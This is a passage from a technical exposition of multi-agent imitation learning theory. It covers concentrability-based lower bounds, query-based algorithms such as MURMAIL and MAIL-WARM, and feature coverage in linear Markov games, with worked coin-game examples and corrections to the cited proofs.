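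In the original version, the expert in player 1's role shows heads 20% of the time in the side room. Swapping the labels on player 1's coin gives a second version, in which the expert shows heads 80% of the time. Player 2 stays in the quiet room in both versions, and the recordings are identical.

Suppose the learner has player 1 show heads with probability p. If player 2 enters the side room and always shows tails, it gains on average

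- 1.5p − 0.5 per round in the original version, and
- 1.5(1 − p) − 0.5 per round in the swapped version.

These two amounts add up to 0.5 for every p. In at least one version, player 2 therefore gains at least 0.25 per round, or 0.25(H − 1) in total. With 50 steps, that is 12.25, the same as for cloning. The uniform placeholder is the best possible guess for this pair of games.

A learner that assumes the recorded play is an equilibrium can infer from player 2's avoidance of the side room that player 1 must have a good way to play there. But this is true in both versions, so the learner still cannot tell which way of playing is good. Rollouts do not help either, since the two versions have the same transitions and differ only in their hidden rewards.

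The corollary in the October paper gives a smaller constant. According to it, for every offline learner there is a game with finite C(E) and infinite C_max in which the learner's expected Nash gap is at least (H − 1)/60, or about 0.8 for 50 steps. This bound grows linearly with the horizon and does not shrink with more data.

### The two-game argument

When the data include s₃ occasionally, learning becomes possible, and the question is how much data it takes. The October paper's theorem gives a lower bound of order C_max/ε² samples for a Nash gap of order ε. Its proof uses two slightly different versions of Matching Pennies in s₃. Player 1's reward is:

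| | Player 2 plays b₁ | Player 2 plays b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays a₁ | 1 + Δ | −1 |
| Player 1 plays a₂ | −1 | 1 |

When Δ = 0, this is the ordinary game, and both players randomize evenly. A positive Δ makes b₁ riskier for player 2 whenever player 1 plays a₁. In equilibrium, player 1 plays a₁ with the probability p that earns it the same against both of player 2's actions:

(1 + Δ)p − (1 − p) = −p + (1 − p), so p = 2/(4 + Δ).

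Its average score is then Δ/(4 + Δ). This is positive, so player 2 prefers s₂.

The first game has Δ = 2ε and the second has Δ = ε. With ε = 0.1, player 1's equilibrium strategy plays a₁ 47.6% of the time in the first game and 48.8% in the second, and player 2's plays b₁ with the same frequencies. To identify the game, the learner has to distinguish these two frequencies using the actions recorded in s₃.

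Telling the two games apart from recorded play is like telling which of two slightly biased coins is being tossed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the coins is the average evidence that one toss provides. Here it is at most ε²/8 per recorded action, so it is at most nε²/8 over n visits. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probability of mistaking the first game for the second plus the probability of the reverse mistake is then at least ½ exp(−nε²/8).

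A mistake causes a loss of order ε, because the two equilibria are within order ε of each other. Combining these facts, the paper finds that any learner's expected loss in s₃ is at least (ε/30) exp(−nε²/8) in one of the two games. The calculation covers only strategies between the two equilibria, and a separate lemma shows that strategies outside this range do worse. The loss can fall well below order ε only if n is at least of order 1/ε².

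The constant in the corollary comes from the same formula. With no visits to s₃, the exponential equals 1. Setting ε to 1/4 gives a loss of 1/120 for each player, or 1/60 for both, at each of the H − 1 steps spent in s₃.

### Repairing the link to the starting state

The calculation measures each player's loss inside s₃ relative to equilibrium play there. But the Nash gap is measured from s₁, where player 2 can also choose s₂ and score zero. Player 2 gains by entering s₃ only if player 1's guaranteed score there is below zero. With the payoffs above, player 1 can prevent this without any data by playing both actions equally often, which gives an average score of Δ/2 against b₁ and 0 against b₂.

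The proof as written therefore does not establish a gap from the starting state, but different payoffs in s₃ solve the problem. For ε = 0.1, we can use this game:

| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −0.55 | 0.65 |

In equilibrium, player 1 shows heads 60% of the time and earns 0.05 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 stays away. In a second game, we swap heads and tails for both players, so the expert shows heads 40% of the time.

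If the clone shows heads with probability p, player 2 can hold the clone's average score to 0.05 − |p − 0.6| in the first game and 0.05 − |p − 0.4| in the second. The clone therefore loses at least 0.05 per round in the first game if p ≤ 1/2, and in the second if p ≥ 1/2. To avoid the loss in both games, the learner has to find out whether the expert favors heads or tails. Player 2's recorded actions don't help, because its equilibrium policy in s₃ randomizes evenly in both games.

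For a general small ε, the expert shows heads with probability ½ + ε in one game and ½ − ε in the other, and a wrong guess loses at least ε/2 per round. Telling the games apart again takes on the order of 1/ε² visits, which restores the theorem's dependence on ε. The coin game with swapped labels already proves the corollary.

### From visits to samples

The remaining factor, C_max, comes from how rarely the data include s₃. Equilibrium play never reaches s₃ in this game, so ordinary recordings of the expert pair would make C_max infinite. The theorem instead allows the recorded states to come from any distribution ρ, and the proof chooses one that gives s₃ probability 1/C_max.

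A visit to s₃ then takes C_max samples on average. The appendix calls C_max the expected number of visits, but it is the expected number of samples per visit. N samples contain about N/C_max visits, and setting this equal to 1/ε² gives

N of order C_max/ε².

With ε = 0.1 and C_max = 1,000, the learner needs about 100 useful visits and therefore about 100,000 samples, ignoring constants. The other 99,900 samples show s₂, where the choice of action makes no difference. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the requirement to 400,000 samples.

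The same reasoning applies to ordinary recordings of the expert pair if one episode in 1,000 starts in s₃ by chance. The recordings then include s₃ at that rate, and Player 2 can still enter s₃ in nearly all the other episodes.

A learner that could go to s₃ and query the expert there would still need on the order of 1/ε² answers, but without the extra factor of C_max.

### Experiments on the lower-bound games

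Both papers report tests of cloning on the games from their proofs. In May, Freihaut and colleagues used a seven-state version of the gate game with γ = 0.9 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. They varied C(E) by mixing two equilibria, one that follows the scoreless path and one that passes through the gate, where both players play safe. An equal mixture gave the smallest C(E) they tested. Making the scoreless path more likely raised C(E), and using only that path made it infinite.

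Cloning learned the equilibrium when C(E) was finite, though less efficiently as C(E) grew, and failed when C(E) was infinite. The seven-state version merges all final states with the same reward, so it tests coverage but not the claim about known transitions, which relies on a separate state for each pair of actions.

That experiment could not show which coefficient matters, because going to the gate is a best response to the expert and so C(E) and C_max become infinite together. In the three-state game, they do not become infinite together.

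In October, Freihaut and colleagues tested cloning on the three-state game with different amounts of coverage of s₃, using ten random seeds for each test. Cloning did worse as coverage fell, even though C(E) stayed constant, and it did not learn the equilibrium at all when C_max was infinite. These results would be expected if C_max predicts how well cloning does and C(E) does not. The experiment tested only cloning, so the evidence that other offline methods fail comes from the proofs.

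### What the bounds leave open

Some games are learnable even when C(E) is infinite. In a game where nobody can ever score, for example, every policy is a best response to every other, so C(E) is infinite if the recordings miss any state that one player can reach alone. But every pair of policies is also an equilibrium, so every learner succeeds. Freihaut and colleagues write that no offline algorithm can learn when C(E) is infinite, but their theorem supports only the worst-case claim that each algorithm fails in some such game.

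The bounds also do not contradict the guarantee that Bergerault and colleagues proved for dominant strategies, because staying out of s₃ is not a dominant strategy for player 2.

The bounds do not settle the exact amount of data either. The October paper calls cloning "rate-optimal" because its upper bound, of order H⁴SA C_max²/ε², depends on ε the same way as the lower bound, but the other factors differ. With three states, two actions, two steps, C_max = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is 9.6 billion trajectories and the lower bound is 100,000 samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

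Most of this difference comes from the square on C_max. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument in the previous section removes the square and lowers the upper bound to 9.6 million, so both bounds grow in proportion to C_max. The remaining factor of 96 is H⁴SA. Freihaut and colleagues leave open how the best possible guarantee depends on the horizon and the numbers of states and actions.

Finally, the proofs assume that the expert's behavior in recorded states contains no information about its behavior in the missing state. In the coin game, the learner could not tell the two versions apart because both fit the expert's recorded behavior equally well. A learner that knew how the expert's choices in different states were related might rule out one version.

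## Algorithms that query the expert at states reached by deviations

An offline learner fails in the coin game because the recordings never show the side room, where player 2 can exploit player 1's clone. A learner with access to the expert can send player 2 into the side room and ask how player 1 should play there. The algorithms in this section all collect their missing data this way, by making one player deviate and asking the expert how the other player should act.

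A few answers are enough to tell the two versions of the coin game apart, because the expert shows heads 20% of the time in one and 80% in the other. With ten answers from the side room, the majority points to the wrong version less than 1% of the time, and there is a tie about 3% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the lower bounds for offline learners. Their proofs fix the distribution ρ of recorded states in advance and make the critical state rare or absent under it. A learner that chooses which states to visit also chooses ρ, the denominator of the concentrability coefficient.

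DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner visits, would not solve the problem by itself. If it starts from recordings of the coin game, it learns to keep player 2 in the quiet room, so neither player enters the side room in later episodes. The learner has to deliberately make player 2 deviate, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they choose the deviation.

### BLADES: trying every deviation

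The deviations that matter are best responses, but an imitation learner can't compute them because it does not see the rewards. BLADES, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead tries every deviation. In each round, the learner runs its current policy against each deviation and queries the expert at the states they reach. It then updates its policy to reduce the largest error it found. BLADES resembles their offline algorithm MALICE, but uses new expert answers instead of reweighting old recordings.

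Like MALICE, BLADES has a regret gap of at most order uHε, but it does not need recordings that cover every state.

Freihaut and colleagues pointed out in May 2025 that the analysis does not give the number of queries BLADES needs, and that the algorithm's computation time grows exponentially with the number of states.

A learner does not need to list all the deviations. Once player 1's policy is fixed, finding the deviation that encounters the most errors means solving a single-agent MDP whose reward is the error. Standard planning methods do this in polynomial time given the transitions and the errors, both of which the learner can estimate.

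### MAIL-BRO: asking for a best response

The May paper introduced two algorithms that run in polynomial time. The simpler one, MAIL-BRO, assumes access to a best-response oracle, a procedure that takes a policy and returns a best response to it. To improve player 1's policy μ_k in round k, the learner does the following:

1. It asks the oracle for a best response to μ_k.
2. It lets the two policies play each other and samples one state S from their play.
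3. It asks the expert for one action A at S.
4. It makes A more likely at S.

The learner improves player 2's policy in the same way, with the roles reversed. After K rounds, it outputs one of its K policy pairs at random, because the guarantee covers the average over all rounds.

The update in step 4 multiplies the probability of each action a by exp(−ηg(a)) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here η is a step size and

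g(a) = μ_k(a | S) − 1 if a = A, and g(a) = μ_k(a | S) otherwise.

Suppose the learner shows heads and tails with equal probability and the expert answers "heads". Then g is −0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, and with η = 0.1 the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. Averaged over the expert's answers, which may be random, g(a) equals the learner's probability of a minus the expert's, so the updates cancel out on average once these probabilities match.

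This update reduces the squared distance between the two policies at S,

‖μE − μ_k‖² = Σ_a (μE(a | S) − μ_k(a | S))².

The squared distance is easier to work with than total variation distance, because a single expert action gives an unbiased estimate of the direction to move in, but using it weakens the guarantee. The analysis bounds the square of the average Nash gap by a constant times the average squared distance. Since the average squared distance shrinks as 1/√K, the Nash gap shrinks only as K^(−1/4), and reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ expert answers and as many oracle calls.

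The paper's full bound is of order SA²/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴), where γ is the discount factor. The proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it applies the performance difference lemma, and restoring it raises the exponent on 1/(1 − γ) from 4 to 8. The theorem's step size also lacks a square root that is necessary for the proof. Neither correction changes the dependence on ε.

The oracle is a strong assumption, because finding a best response normally requires knowing the rewards. MAIL-BRO therefore suits cases where someone else, such as a strong opponent who knows the payoffs, can show how to exploit the learner's policy.

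### MURMAIL: going where learner and expert disagree

The other algorithm in the May paper, MURMAIL (Maximum Uncertainty Response Multi-Agent Imitation Learning), needs no oracle. Instead of a best response, it looks for the opponent policy y_k that maximizes the average squared distance between expert and learner over the states reached when μ_k plays against y_k.

A best response to μ_k is one of the candidates in this search, so it can't lead to a larger average disagreement than y_k does. If the learner agrees with the expert along the path of y_k, it also agrees along the path of any exploiter. The search is a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the disagreement, which the learner can estimate without knowing the game's rewards.

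To do so, it asks the expert twice at the same state. Expanding the square gives

‖μE − μ_k‖² = Σ_a μE(a)² − 2 Σ_a μE(a) μ_k(a) + Σ_a μ_k(a)².

The first sum is the probability that two independent expert answers A and A′ agree. The second is the average probability that the learner gives to an expert answer. The learner can calculate the third from its own policy. This leads to the estimate

1{A = A′} − 2μ_k(A) + Σ_a μ_k(a)²,

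where 1{A = A′} is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they do not.

Suppose there are two actions. The expert always takes the first, so its policy is (1, 0), and the learner chooses each with equal probability, so its policy is (0.5, 0.5). The two answers always agree, so the estimate is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the true squared distance, 0.5² + 0.5².

When the expert randomizes, the estimate is right only on average. In the side room, the expert shows heads 20% of the time and an untrained learner 50% of the time, so the true squared distance is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Two expert answers agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The estimate is 0.5 when they agree and −0.5 when they do not, so its average is 0.68 × 0.5 − 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.18.

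A single answer from the expert would not be enough. If the learner chooses evenly between two actions, the squared distance between its policy and any single answer is 0.5, even when the expert also chooses evenly and the learner is already perfect. An opponent guided by that distance would seek out states where the expert randomizes instead of states where the learner is wrong.

In each round, MURMAIL searches for y_k with UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that explores with bonuses, as FRA-IL does. The learner then samples a state from the match between μ_k and y_k and updates its policy there as in MAIL-BRO.

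This search uses most of the queries. Because the analysis works with the square of the Nash gap, the search must be accurate to within order ε², which takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps. The algorithm repeats the search in each of about 1/ε⁴ rounds, so the total is of order 1/ε⁸, and halving the gap takes 256 times as many queries. The paper's full bound is S⁴A⁵/((1 − γ)¹²ε⁸), and the factor missing from MAIL-BRO's proof also affects this bound's horizon exponent.

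Every update to the learner's policy changes its disagreement with the expert, creating a new search problem. The May paper suggests starting each search from the previous solution, since the policy changes little between rounds, and reusing the expert's answers from the search to update the policy. The proof does not allow this reuse, but the paper reports that it often helps in practice. If recordings exist, the learner can clone them first, so that the search concentrates on states missing from the recordings.

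### MAIL-WARM: exploring first and cloning afterwards

In October 2025, Freihaut and colleagues reduced the number of queries from order 1/ε⁸ to order 1/ε² with an algorithm called MAIL-WARM. It explores only once, before it learns anything about the expert's policy.

This works because the performance difference lemma has two forms. BLADES, MAIL-BRO and MURMAIL measure errors at the states reached when the deviating player faces the learner, and those states change with the learner's policy. MAIL-WARM uses the expert-weighted form, in which the deviating player faces the expert. The expert's policy is fixed, so the deviating player always explores the same MDP, and data from that MDP stay useful whatever policy cloning produces.

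The learner still doesn't know which deviation a best response would choose, so it prepares for all of them. It uses reward-free exploration, a technique that Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020 for single-agent reinforcement learning. To clone player 2's expert policy νE, it takes these steps:

1. Player 2 follows νE throughout. For each state s and step h, the learner sets up an artificial reward that pays player 1 for being in s at step h and for nothing else.
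2. For each of these SH targets, a reinforcement learning method called EULER practices reaching it for N₀ episodes. The learner stores all the policies that EULER tries.
3. The learner runs N more episodes. In each one, player 1 follows a policy drawn at random from the store, while the learner records player 2's actions.
4. The learner applies ordinary behavior cloning to these recordings.

It then repeats the procedure with the roles swapped to clone player 1.

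In the coin game with 50 steps, player 2 has 3 × 50 = 150 targets to practice. Of these, 49 are being in the side room at one of steps 2 through 50. Player 2 can reach each of them by entering the side room at the start, so roughly a third of the stored policies are meant to do that. The side room was missing from the original recordings but appears in a large share of the new ones.

### Coverage of reachable states

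MAIL-WARM guarantees that no deviation reaches a state-action pair more than 2SAH times as often as the pair appears in the data. Let m be the highest probability with which any deviation can reach state s at step h. A fraction 1/(SH) of the stored policies come from training to reach s at step h. If N₀ is large enough, these policies do so with probability at least m/2 on average, so s has probability at least m/(2SH) at step h in the data. The factor A arises because the data must also cover each of the deviating player's actions in that state.

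That last requirement matters in reinforcement learning, where the learner must later learn which actions are good. Here the learner only copies the other player, so covering the states should be enough. Replacing 2SAH with 2SH would then reduce the final bound by a factor of A².

Some states are so hard to reach that EULER can't learn to reach them in N₀ episodes. MAIL-WARM ignores every state that no deviation reaches with probability δ or more. An exploiter can't reach those states often, so together they add at most order SAH²δ to the Nash gap. Setting δ to ε/(SAH²) keeps this addition to at most order ε. With 72 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, the learner can ignore any state that comes up less than once in 28,800 episodes, whatever the deviating player does.

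The paper uses EULER because its guarantee improves when the best achievable reward is small. For a state reachable with probability δ, EULER needs on the order of 1/δ episodes, whereas an algorithm whose guarantee shrinks only as 1/√N₀ would need on the order of 1/δ².

The rest of the analysis is the one for behavior cloning, with SAH in place of C_max. Cloning needs H⁴SA C_max²/ε² trajectories, so MAIL-WARM needs about

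H⁴SA (SAH)²/ε² = H⁶S³A³/ε²

episodes in step 3. With H expert answers per episode, that makes H⁷S³A³/ε² answers, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No coefficient remains that depends on the original recordings.

| Algorithm | How it chooses deviations | Whom the deviating player faces | Expert answers | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADES | Tries all of them | The learner | Not calculated | Not calculated |
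| MAIL-BRO | Asks an oracle for a best response | The learner | Order 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | Seeks the largest disagreement | The learner | Order 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | Aims for each state in turn | The expert | Order 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

MAIL-WARM also extends to more than two players. Each player in turn explores while the others follow the expert, and the learner clones each player from all the episodes in which that player followed the expert. The required number of episodes grows as n⁴ for n players, although the paper's text describes the growth as quadratic. Both rates are polynomial, whereas the number of joint actions grows exponentially with n. Freihaut and colleagues note that this exponential growth affects learning a Nash equilibrium without an expert. An imitation learner avoids it because the expert has already found the equilibrium.

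### Why order 1/ε² queries are necessary

In general, no algorithm can improve on 1/ε², even if it can query the expert at any state. The October paper shows this with a single-state game, which is one of the two slightly different versions of Matching Pennies from the offline lower bound. Exploration doesn't help because there are no other states. The learner has to use the expert's random actions to tell the two versions apart, which takes on the order of 1/ε² answers, as in the offline proof. The problem with the link to the starting state does not arise, because player 2 cannot avoid the game.

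The bound depends on the expert randomizing and revealing only its chosen action. One answer would be enough in this game if the expert reported its probabilities or were known to be deterministic.

The lower bound contains no factors for the number of states (S), actions (A) or steps (H), but the upper bound for MAIL-WARM contains H⁷S³A³. For 72 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that factor is about 240 trillion. The paper leaves open how much of this factor is unavoidable.

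### When queries need less expert data than recordings

The comparison with behavior cloning depends on how well the recordings cover deviations. The October paper gives upper bounds of H⁴SA C_max²/ε² for cloning and H⁷S³A³/ε² for MAIL-WARM. The accuracy ε cancels when we set them equal, leaving

C_max = H^(3/2) SA.

With H = 10, S = 72 and A = 4, the two bounds are equal near C_max = 9,100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. C_max would be this large if an opponent could always force a state that appears in only one of 9,100 recorded episodes. At lower values of C_max, which mean better coverage, cloning has the smaller bound.

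But the formula for cloning counts trajectories, each of which contains H expert actions per player, while the one for MAIL-WARM counts single answers. If we count single answers for both, the bounds cross at C_max = SAH, or 2,880. We would expect this, since MAIL-WARM amounts to cloning from data with a coverage factor of order SAH.

Neither figure includes the expert's actions during the warm-up, when the expert plays against EULER for N₀ episodes per target. The theorem requires N₀ to be of order S³A²H⁶/ε. Multiplying by the SH targets and by H steps per episode gives S⁴A²H⁸/ε further expert actions. For ε = 1, this is 180 times the count for the final recordings, and it moves the crossing point from 2,880 to about 39,000. The warm-up grows only as 1/ε, so it doesn't affect the rate for very small ε, but in this example it exceeds the count for the final recordings until ε falls below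 about 0.006.

All these numbers compare worst-case guarantees, so they don't show which method will do better in a particular game. But when C_max is infinite, cloning has no guarantee, while MAIL-WARM's still holds.

### Experiments

The May paper also ran MURMAIL on the seven-state version of the gate game. MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap even when the recordings missed the gate entirely, but cloning learned faster when the recordings included the gate often enough. Cloning was also faster in a randomly generated game with ten states and three actions per player, where every episode started in a random state, so the recordings covered everything.

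The October paper compared cloning, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM on the 3 × 3 grid world described earlier, with experts playing either a single equilibrium or a mixture of several. The first player to reach the goal scores 1 and the other loses 1. Each player can move in four directions, and a move into a wall or the other player has no effect, so the two never share a square. The researchers repeated each test with ten random seeds and used the true rewards to measure how exploitable the learned policies were.

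The Nash gaps of MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM kept falling as the number of queries grew, unlike that of cloning. MAIL-WARM needed significantly fewer queries than MURMAIL. Mixing equilibria had helped cloning but made no difference to the two interactive methods.

The algorithms in the experiment differed from those in the theorems. MAIL-WARM used Q-learning, a simpler reinforcement learning method, in place of EULER, with 100 iterations per target. MURMAIL averaged 100 updates at a time to speed up learning. The paper counts queries as the number of states sampled from the collected dataset, which apparently leaves out the expert's play during the warm-up. The results therefore support the claim that exploration fixes the coverage problem more strongly than they support MAIL-WARM's exact advantage over MURMAIL.

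Many of the 72 states were also out of reach once one player followed the expert. If the expert never enters a particular square, the eight states with that player on it never arise. The learner then has far fewer states to cover than the bound assumes. This is one reason an experiment on this board could run on a laptop even though the bound is in the trillions.

### The price of queries

All four algorithms need an expert who can answer in any state the learner reaches, including states the expert would never enter. A program that computes its policy for the whole game can do this, but a human expert may have no settled strategy for positions that arise only after unusual play. Copying the expert's answers also doesn't help if they are poor. If the expert in the coin game showed heads half the time in the side room, for example, Player 2 could gain 0.25 per round against the expert itself,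 so the expert pair would not be an equilibrium and the guarantees would not apply.

MURMAIL also needs two independent answers at the same state, but a person asked twice in a row may repeat the first answer. The expert would then appear deterministic, and the learner would overestimate the disagreement. In the side room, its estimate would be 0.5 instead of 0.18.

MAIL-WARM needs the expert to both play and answer queries, because the deviating player explores against the expert's policy. A learner can arrange this by querying the expert at every step of the warm-up and executing the answer. The extra queries matter little if the expert is a program that takes little compute to run, but they would be impractical if the expert were a person, who would have to play thousands of games against an opponent exploring deviations.

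In return, MAIL-WARM visits only states that one player can reach against the expert. In one version of the coin game, the side room opens only if both players turn a key, which neither expert does. The expert never turns its key during MAIL-WARM's exploration, so the learner wastes no queries on the side room. An untrained learner in MURMAIL might turn its key half the time, and the opponent could then lead it into the side room. MURMAIL would query the expert there until the learner stopped turning its key.

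The learner has to visit bad states to learn about them. To learn how a driver should react when another car swerves into its lane, the learner has to make a car swerve. Visiting bad states is harmless in a board game or a simulator but not on a road. MAIL-WARM tries to reach every state that a deviation can lead to, and it cannot distinguish the dangerous ones because it does not observe the rewards.

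Freihaut and colleagues acknowledge that these methods require an expert who can be queried, and one is not always available. Their analysis of MAIL-WARM covers only games with a fixed number of steps, because it relies on a guarantee for EULER that has no known counterpart for infinite horizons. The algorithm also learns to reach each state separately, so it is feasible only when the number of states is small.

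## Linear Markov games and the features that can replace coverage

MAIL-WARM learns to reach every state separately. That is manageable on a board with 72 states, but Connect Four has more than four trillion positions, and a learner will see only a tiny fraction of them. It can play well in the rest only if what it learns in one position also applies to similar ones.

*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, which Luca Viano, Till Freihaut and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, extends the theory to linear Markov games. It describes each state-action pair with d features, and its bounds depend on d rather than on the number of states.

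### Linear transitions and shared parameters

Let φ(s, a) be the feature vector of state s and action a, scaled so that its length is at most 1. In a linear Markov game, the probability of each next state is a weighted sum of these features. If player 2 follows the expert policy νE, player 1 faces the transition probabilities

Σ_b νE(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b) = ⟨φ(s, a), M(s′)⟩.

Here M(s′) is a list of d weights for the next state s′, and these weights do not depend on s or a. The average reward has the same form, with its own weights. The learner knows the features but not the weights, whose size is bounded by a constant B. The same holds for player 2 when player 1 follows the expert.

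Each player's features describe only that player's own action, because the other players count as part of the environment. Features of joint actions could represent more games, but in the tabular case their number would grow exponentially with the number of players.

The paper's appendix requires linearity for every policy the opponent might follow, a much stronger condition. Suppose an action has the same features in two states. The next-state probabilities would have to stay equal even if the opponent changed its action in only one state, so the opponent's action could not affect the transitions in either state. But the proofs use linear transitions only for an opponent who follows the expert, so the weaker condition is enough.

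The second assumption is realizability. The clone chooses actions with probabilities

π_h(a | s) proportional to exp(η⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩),

where θ_h is a list of d parameters for step h, and η controls how strongly the policy favors actions with high scores. The expert's policy must be a limit of such policies as η grows, which allows for actions the expert never takes. This rules out some experts. If two actions have identical features in a state, the formula gives them equal probability, so the clone cannot copy an expert who always picks one of them.

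The shared parameters let a clone act sensibly in states it has never seen. In the coin game, player 1's expert shows heads 20% of the time in the side room. Suppose the players also show coins in the quiet room, where nothing is at stake, and the expert shows heads at the same rate there. Let one feature distinguish heads from tails in the same way in both rooms, while other features identify the room. The room features are the same for heads and tails, so they cancel out of the odds of heads, and a single parameter sets those odds in both rooms. The clone learns this parameter in the quiet room and then plays correctly in the side room without having seen it.

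This kind of inference is impossible in the games used to prove the offline lower bounds, because the recorded actions contain no information about the missing state.

### Coverage of feature directions

The paper measures coverage by comparing the features that a deviation produces with those in the recordings. Let φ̄_h be the average feature vector at step h when one player deviates and the other follows the expert. The recordings are summarized by a d × d matrix,

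Λ_h = E[φ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ] + λI,

where the average is over the expert pair's play, a is the expert action of the player who will deviate, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The feature-level coefficient is

C_φ,max = max √(φ̄_hᵀ Λ_h⁻¹ φ̄_h).

The maximum is over steps, players, and all best responses to policies the learner might output. If the squared component of the recorded features along some direction averages 0.01, a deviation whose average feature vector has length 1 in that direction gives a value of 10.

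This coefficient appears in a change of measure. Let d_h(s) be the probability of state s at step h under the deviation, ρ_h(s) its probability in the recordings, and e(s) the clone's error there. Linearity means that d_h(s) = ⟨φ̄_{h−1}, M(s)⟩, so the average error under the deviation is

Σ_s d_h(s) e(s) = ⟨φ̄_{h−1}, Σ_s M(s) e(s)⟩.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality splits this into two factors. The first is the norm in the definition of C_φ,max, taken at step h − 1. Apart from a small term for λ, the square of the second factor is the average over recorded play of the squared expected error at the next step. By Jensen's inequality, that is at most the average squared error on the recorded states. Together,

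Σ_s d_h(s) e(s) ≤ C_φ,max √(Σ_s ρ_h(s) e(s)² + λB²).

The features come from the step before the error, although the paper's main text sometimes gives both the same index. The mismatch doesn't affect the result, because C_φ,max covers all steps and step 1 needs no conversion, since every policy has the same starting distribution.

The deviating player's actions matter here, even though the errors are in the other player's clone, because those actions determine where play goes next. If two actions have the same features, they lead to the same next states, so recordings of one also cover the other.

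With λ = 1/N, behavior cloning reaches a Nash gap of ε with

N of order H⁵ C_φ,max² d B² / ε²

trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear, and the number of actions appears only in a logarithm.

### Constant features and one-hot features

The coefficient is smallest when every state and action has the same feature. If that feature is c, then Λ is c² for λ = 0, and C_φ,max is √(c · c⁻² · c) = 1. The paper notes that C_max could be infinite while this coefficient is 1, but adds that constant features cannot describe most games. They require the next state to have the same distribution whatever the current state and action are, and they force the clone to choose uniformly at random. In such a game, no deviation can change the distribution of visited states, so C_max is also 1.

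At the other extreme, one-hot features give every state-action pair its own feature. Any tabular game is linear in these features, with d = SA, because M(s′) can simply list the transition probabilities. For λ = 0, the coefficient compares the probability of each pair under the deviation, d(s, a), with its probability in the recordings, ρ(s, a):

C_φ,max = max √(Σ d(s, a)² / ρ(s, a)).

If the deviation always reaches the same state-action pair, and the expert policies reach that pair with probability p, the formula for C_φ,max gives 1/√p. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* says that C_φ,max reduces to C_max in this case, but C_max is 1/p. For a state that makes up 1% of the recordings, where the expert always takes the same action as the deviating player, C_φ,max is 10 and C_max is 100. The bound for cloning squares C_φ,max, so the number of trajectories grows in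 proportion to C_max, which agrees with the tabular bound after the Cauchy–Schwarz improvement.

The paper also states that C_φ,max never exceeds C_max, but this is not true in general. If the players repeat Matching Pennies in a single state, C_max is 1. Under one-hot features, a player who always shows heads uses a state-action pair that makes up half the recordings, so C_φ,max is √2. If a best response uses an action the expert never takes, C_φ,max is infinite under the same features, even if the action leads to no new state. The correct bound, which holds for every feature map, is that C_φ,max² is at most the largest ratio over state-action pairs.

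Better features can remove the problem of unused actions. In the version of the coin game where one episode in 1,000 starts in the side room, C_max is 1,000. Suppose player 2 also loses 0.2 by entering the room, the same as in a round there against the expert. With one-hot features, C_φ,max is infinite because the expert never enters.

Player 2 could instead have three features: whether the action leads to the quiet room, whether it leads to the side room, and which side of the coin player 2 shows there. Against the expert, entering the side room has the same consequences as playing a round in it. These features reflect that, so the rare episodes that start in the side room also cover entering it. The worst deviation enters the side room and always shows tails. Player 2's expert shows tails in 40% of the side-room rounds, which holds player 1 to an average of 0.2 whichever side player 1 shows.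 C_φ,max is then 1/√(0.001 × 0.4) = 50.

### States that no feature map can cover

The paper suggests that cloning can have a guarantee even when C_max is infinite. Under exact linearity, its theorem does not provide one.

Suppose a deviation has probability m > 0 of reaching, at step h, a set U of states that the expert pair never visits at that step. Let M(U) be the sum of the weights M(s) over the states in U. Every state and joint action in the expert pair's play at the previous step has zero probability of leading to U, so its feature vector has inner product 0 with M(U). But the deviation's average feature vector at the previous step has inner product m with M(U). This average therefore has a component in a direction that no recorded feature covers, which makes C_φ,max infinite for λ = 0.

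A positive λ keeps the coefficient C_φ,max finite, but the bound on the Nash gap still doesn't approach zero as N grows. For λ = 1/N, setting e(s) to 1 in U and 0 elsewhere in the change of measure shows that C_φ,max is at least m√N/B, so it grows as fast as the cloning error shrinks.

No feature map can therefore give a finite coefficient in the original coin game, where the expert never visits the side room. The theorem does not explain why the clone that learned about the side room from coins in the quiet room still succeeded. It succeeded because realizability determined its behavior in the side room.

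The same change of measure holds for any nonnegative function e, so we can choose e proportional to d_h/ρ_h. For λ = 0, this shows that C_φ,max is at least √(Σ_s d_h(s)²/ρ_h(s)), the factor in the improved tabular bound. Converting errors through features is therefore no better than converting them through states. The statistical gain comes from the clone's error on the recordings, which falls from order √(SA/N) to order √(d/N). A clone with few parameters can learn the right action for a state that the expert occasionally visits but the data happen to omit.

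A learner still needs queries when some best response produces features in a direction that the recordings barely cover. Every state that a best response can reach but the expert never visits creates such a direction. A rarely used action can create one too, unless its consequences resemble those of more common actions.

The tabular lower bound also applies to linear games because every tabular game is a linear game. An offline method that worked in all linear games would work in the three-state game, but Freihaut and colleagues proved that no offline method can learn that game without coverage of the third state.

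The linear theorem assumes recordings of the expert pair, so it should be compared with the version with chance starts, where an offline learner needs on the order of 1,000/ε² episodes. With shared features, C_φ,max² is within a constant factor of 1,000, so the bound for cloning has the right dependence on C_φ,max and ε in this family of games.

### Exploring unfamiliar directions

The paper's interactive algorithm, LSVI-UCB-ZERO-BC, follows the same plan as MAIL-WARM: explore against the expert, then clone. But it explores feature directions instead of practicing one state at a time. To clone player 2, it does the following:

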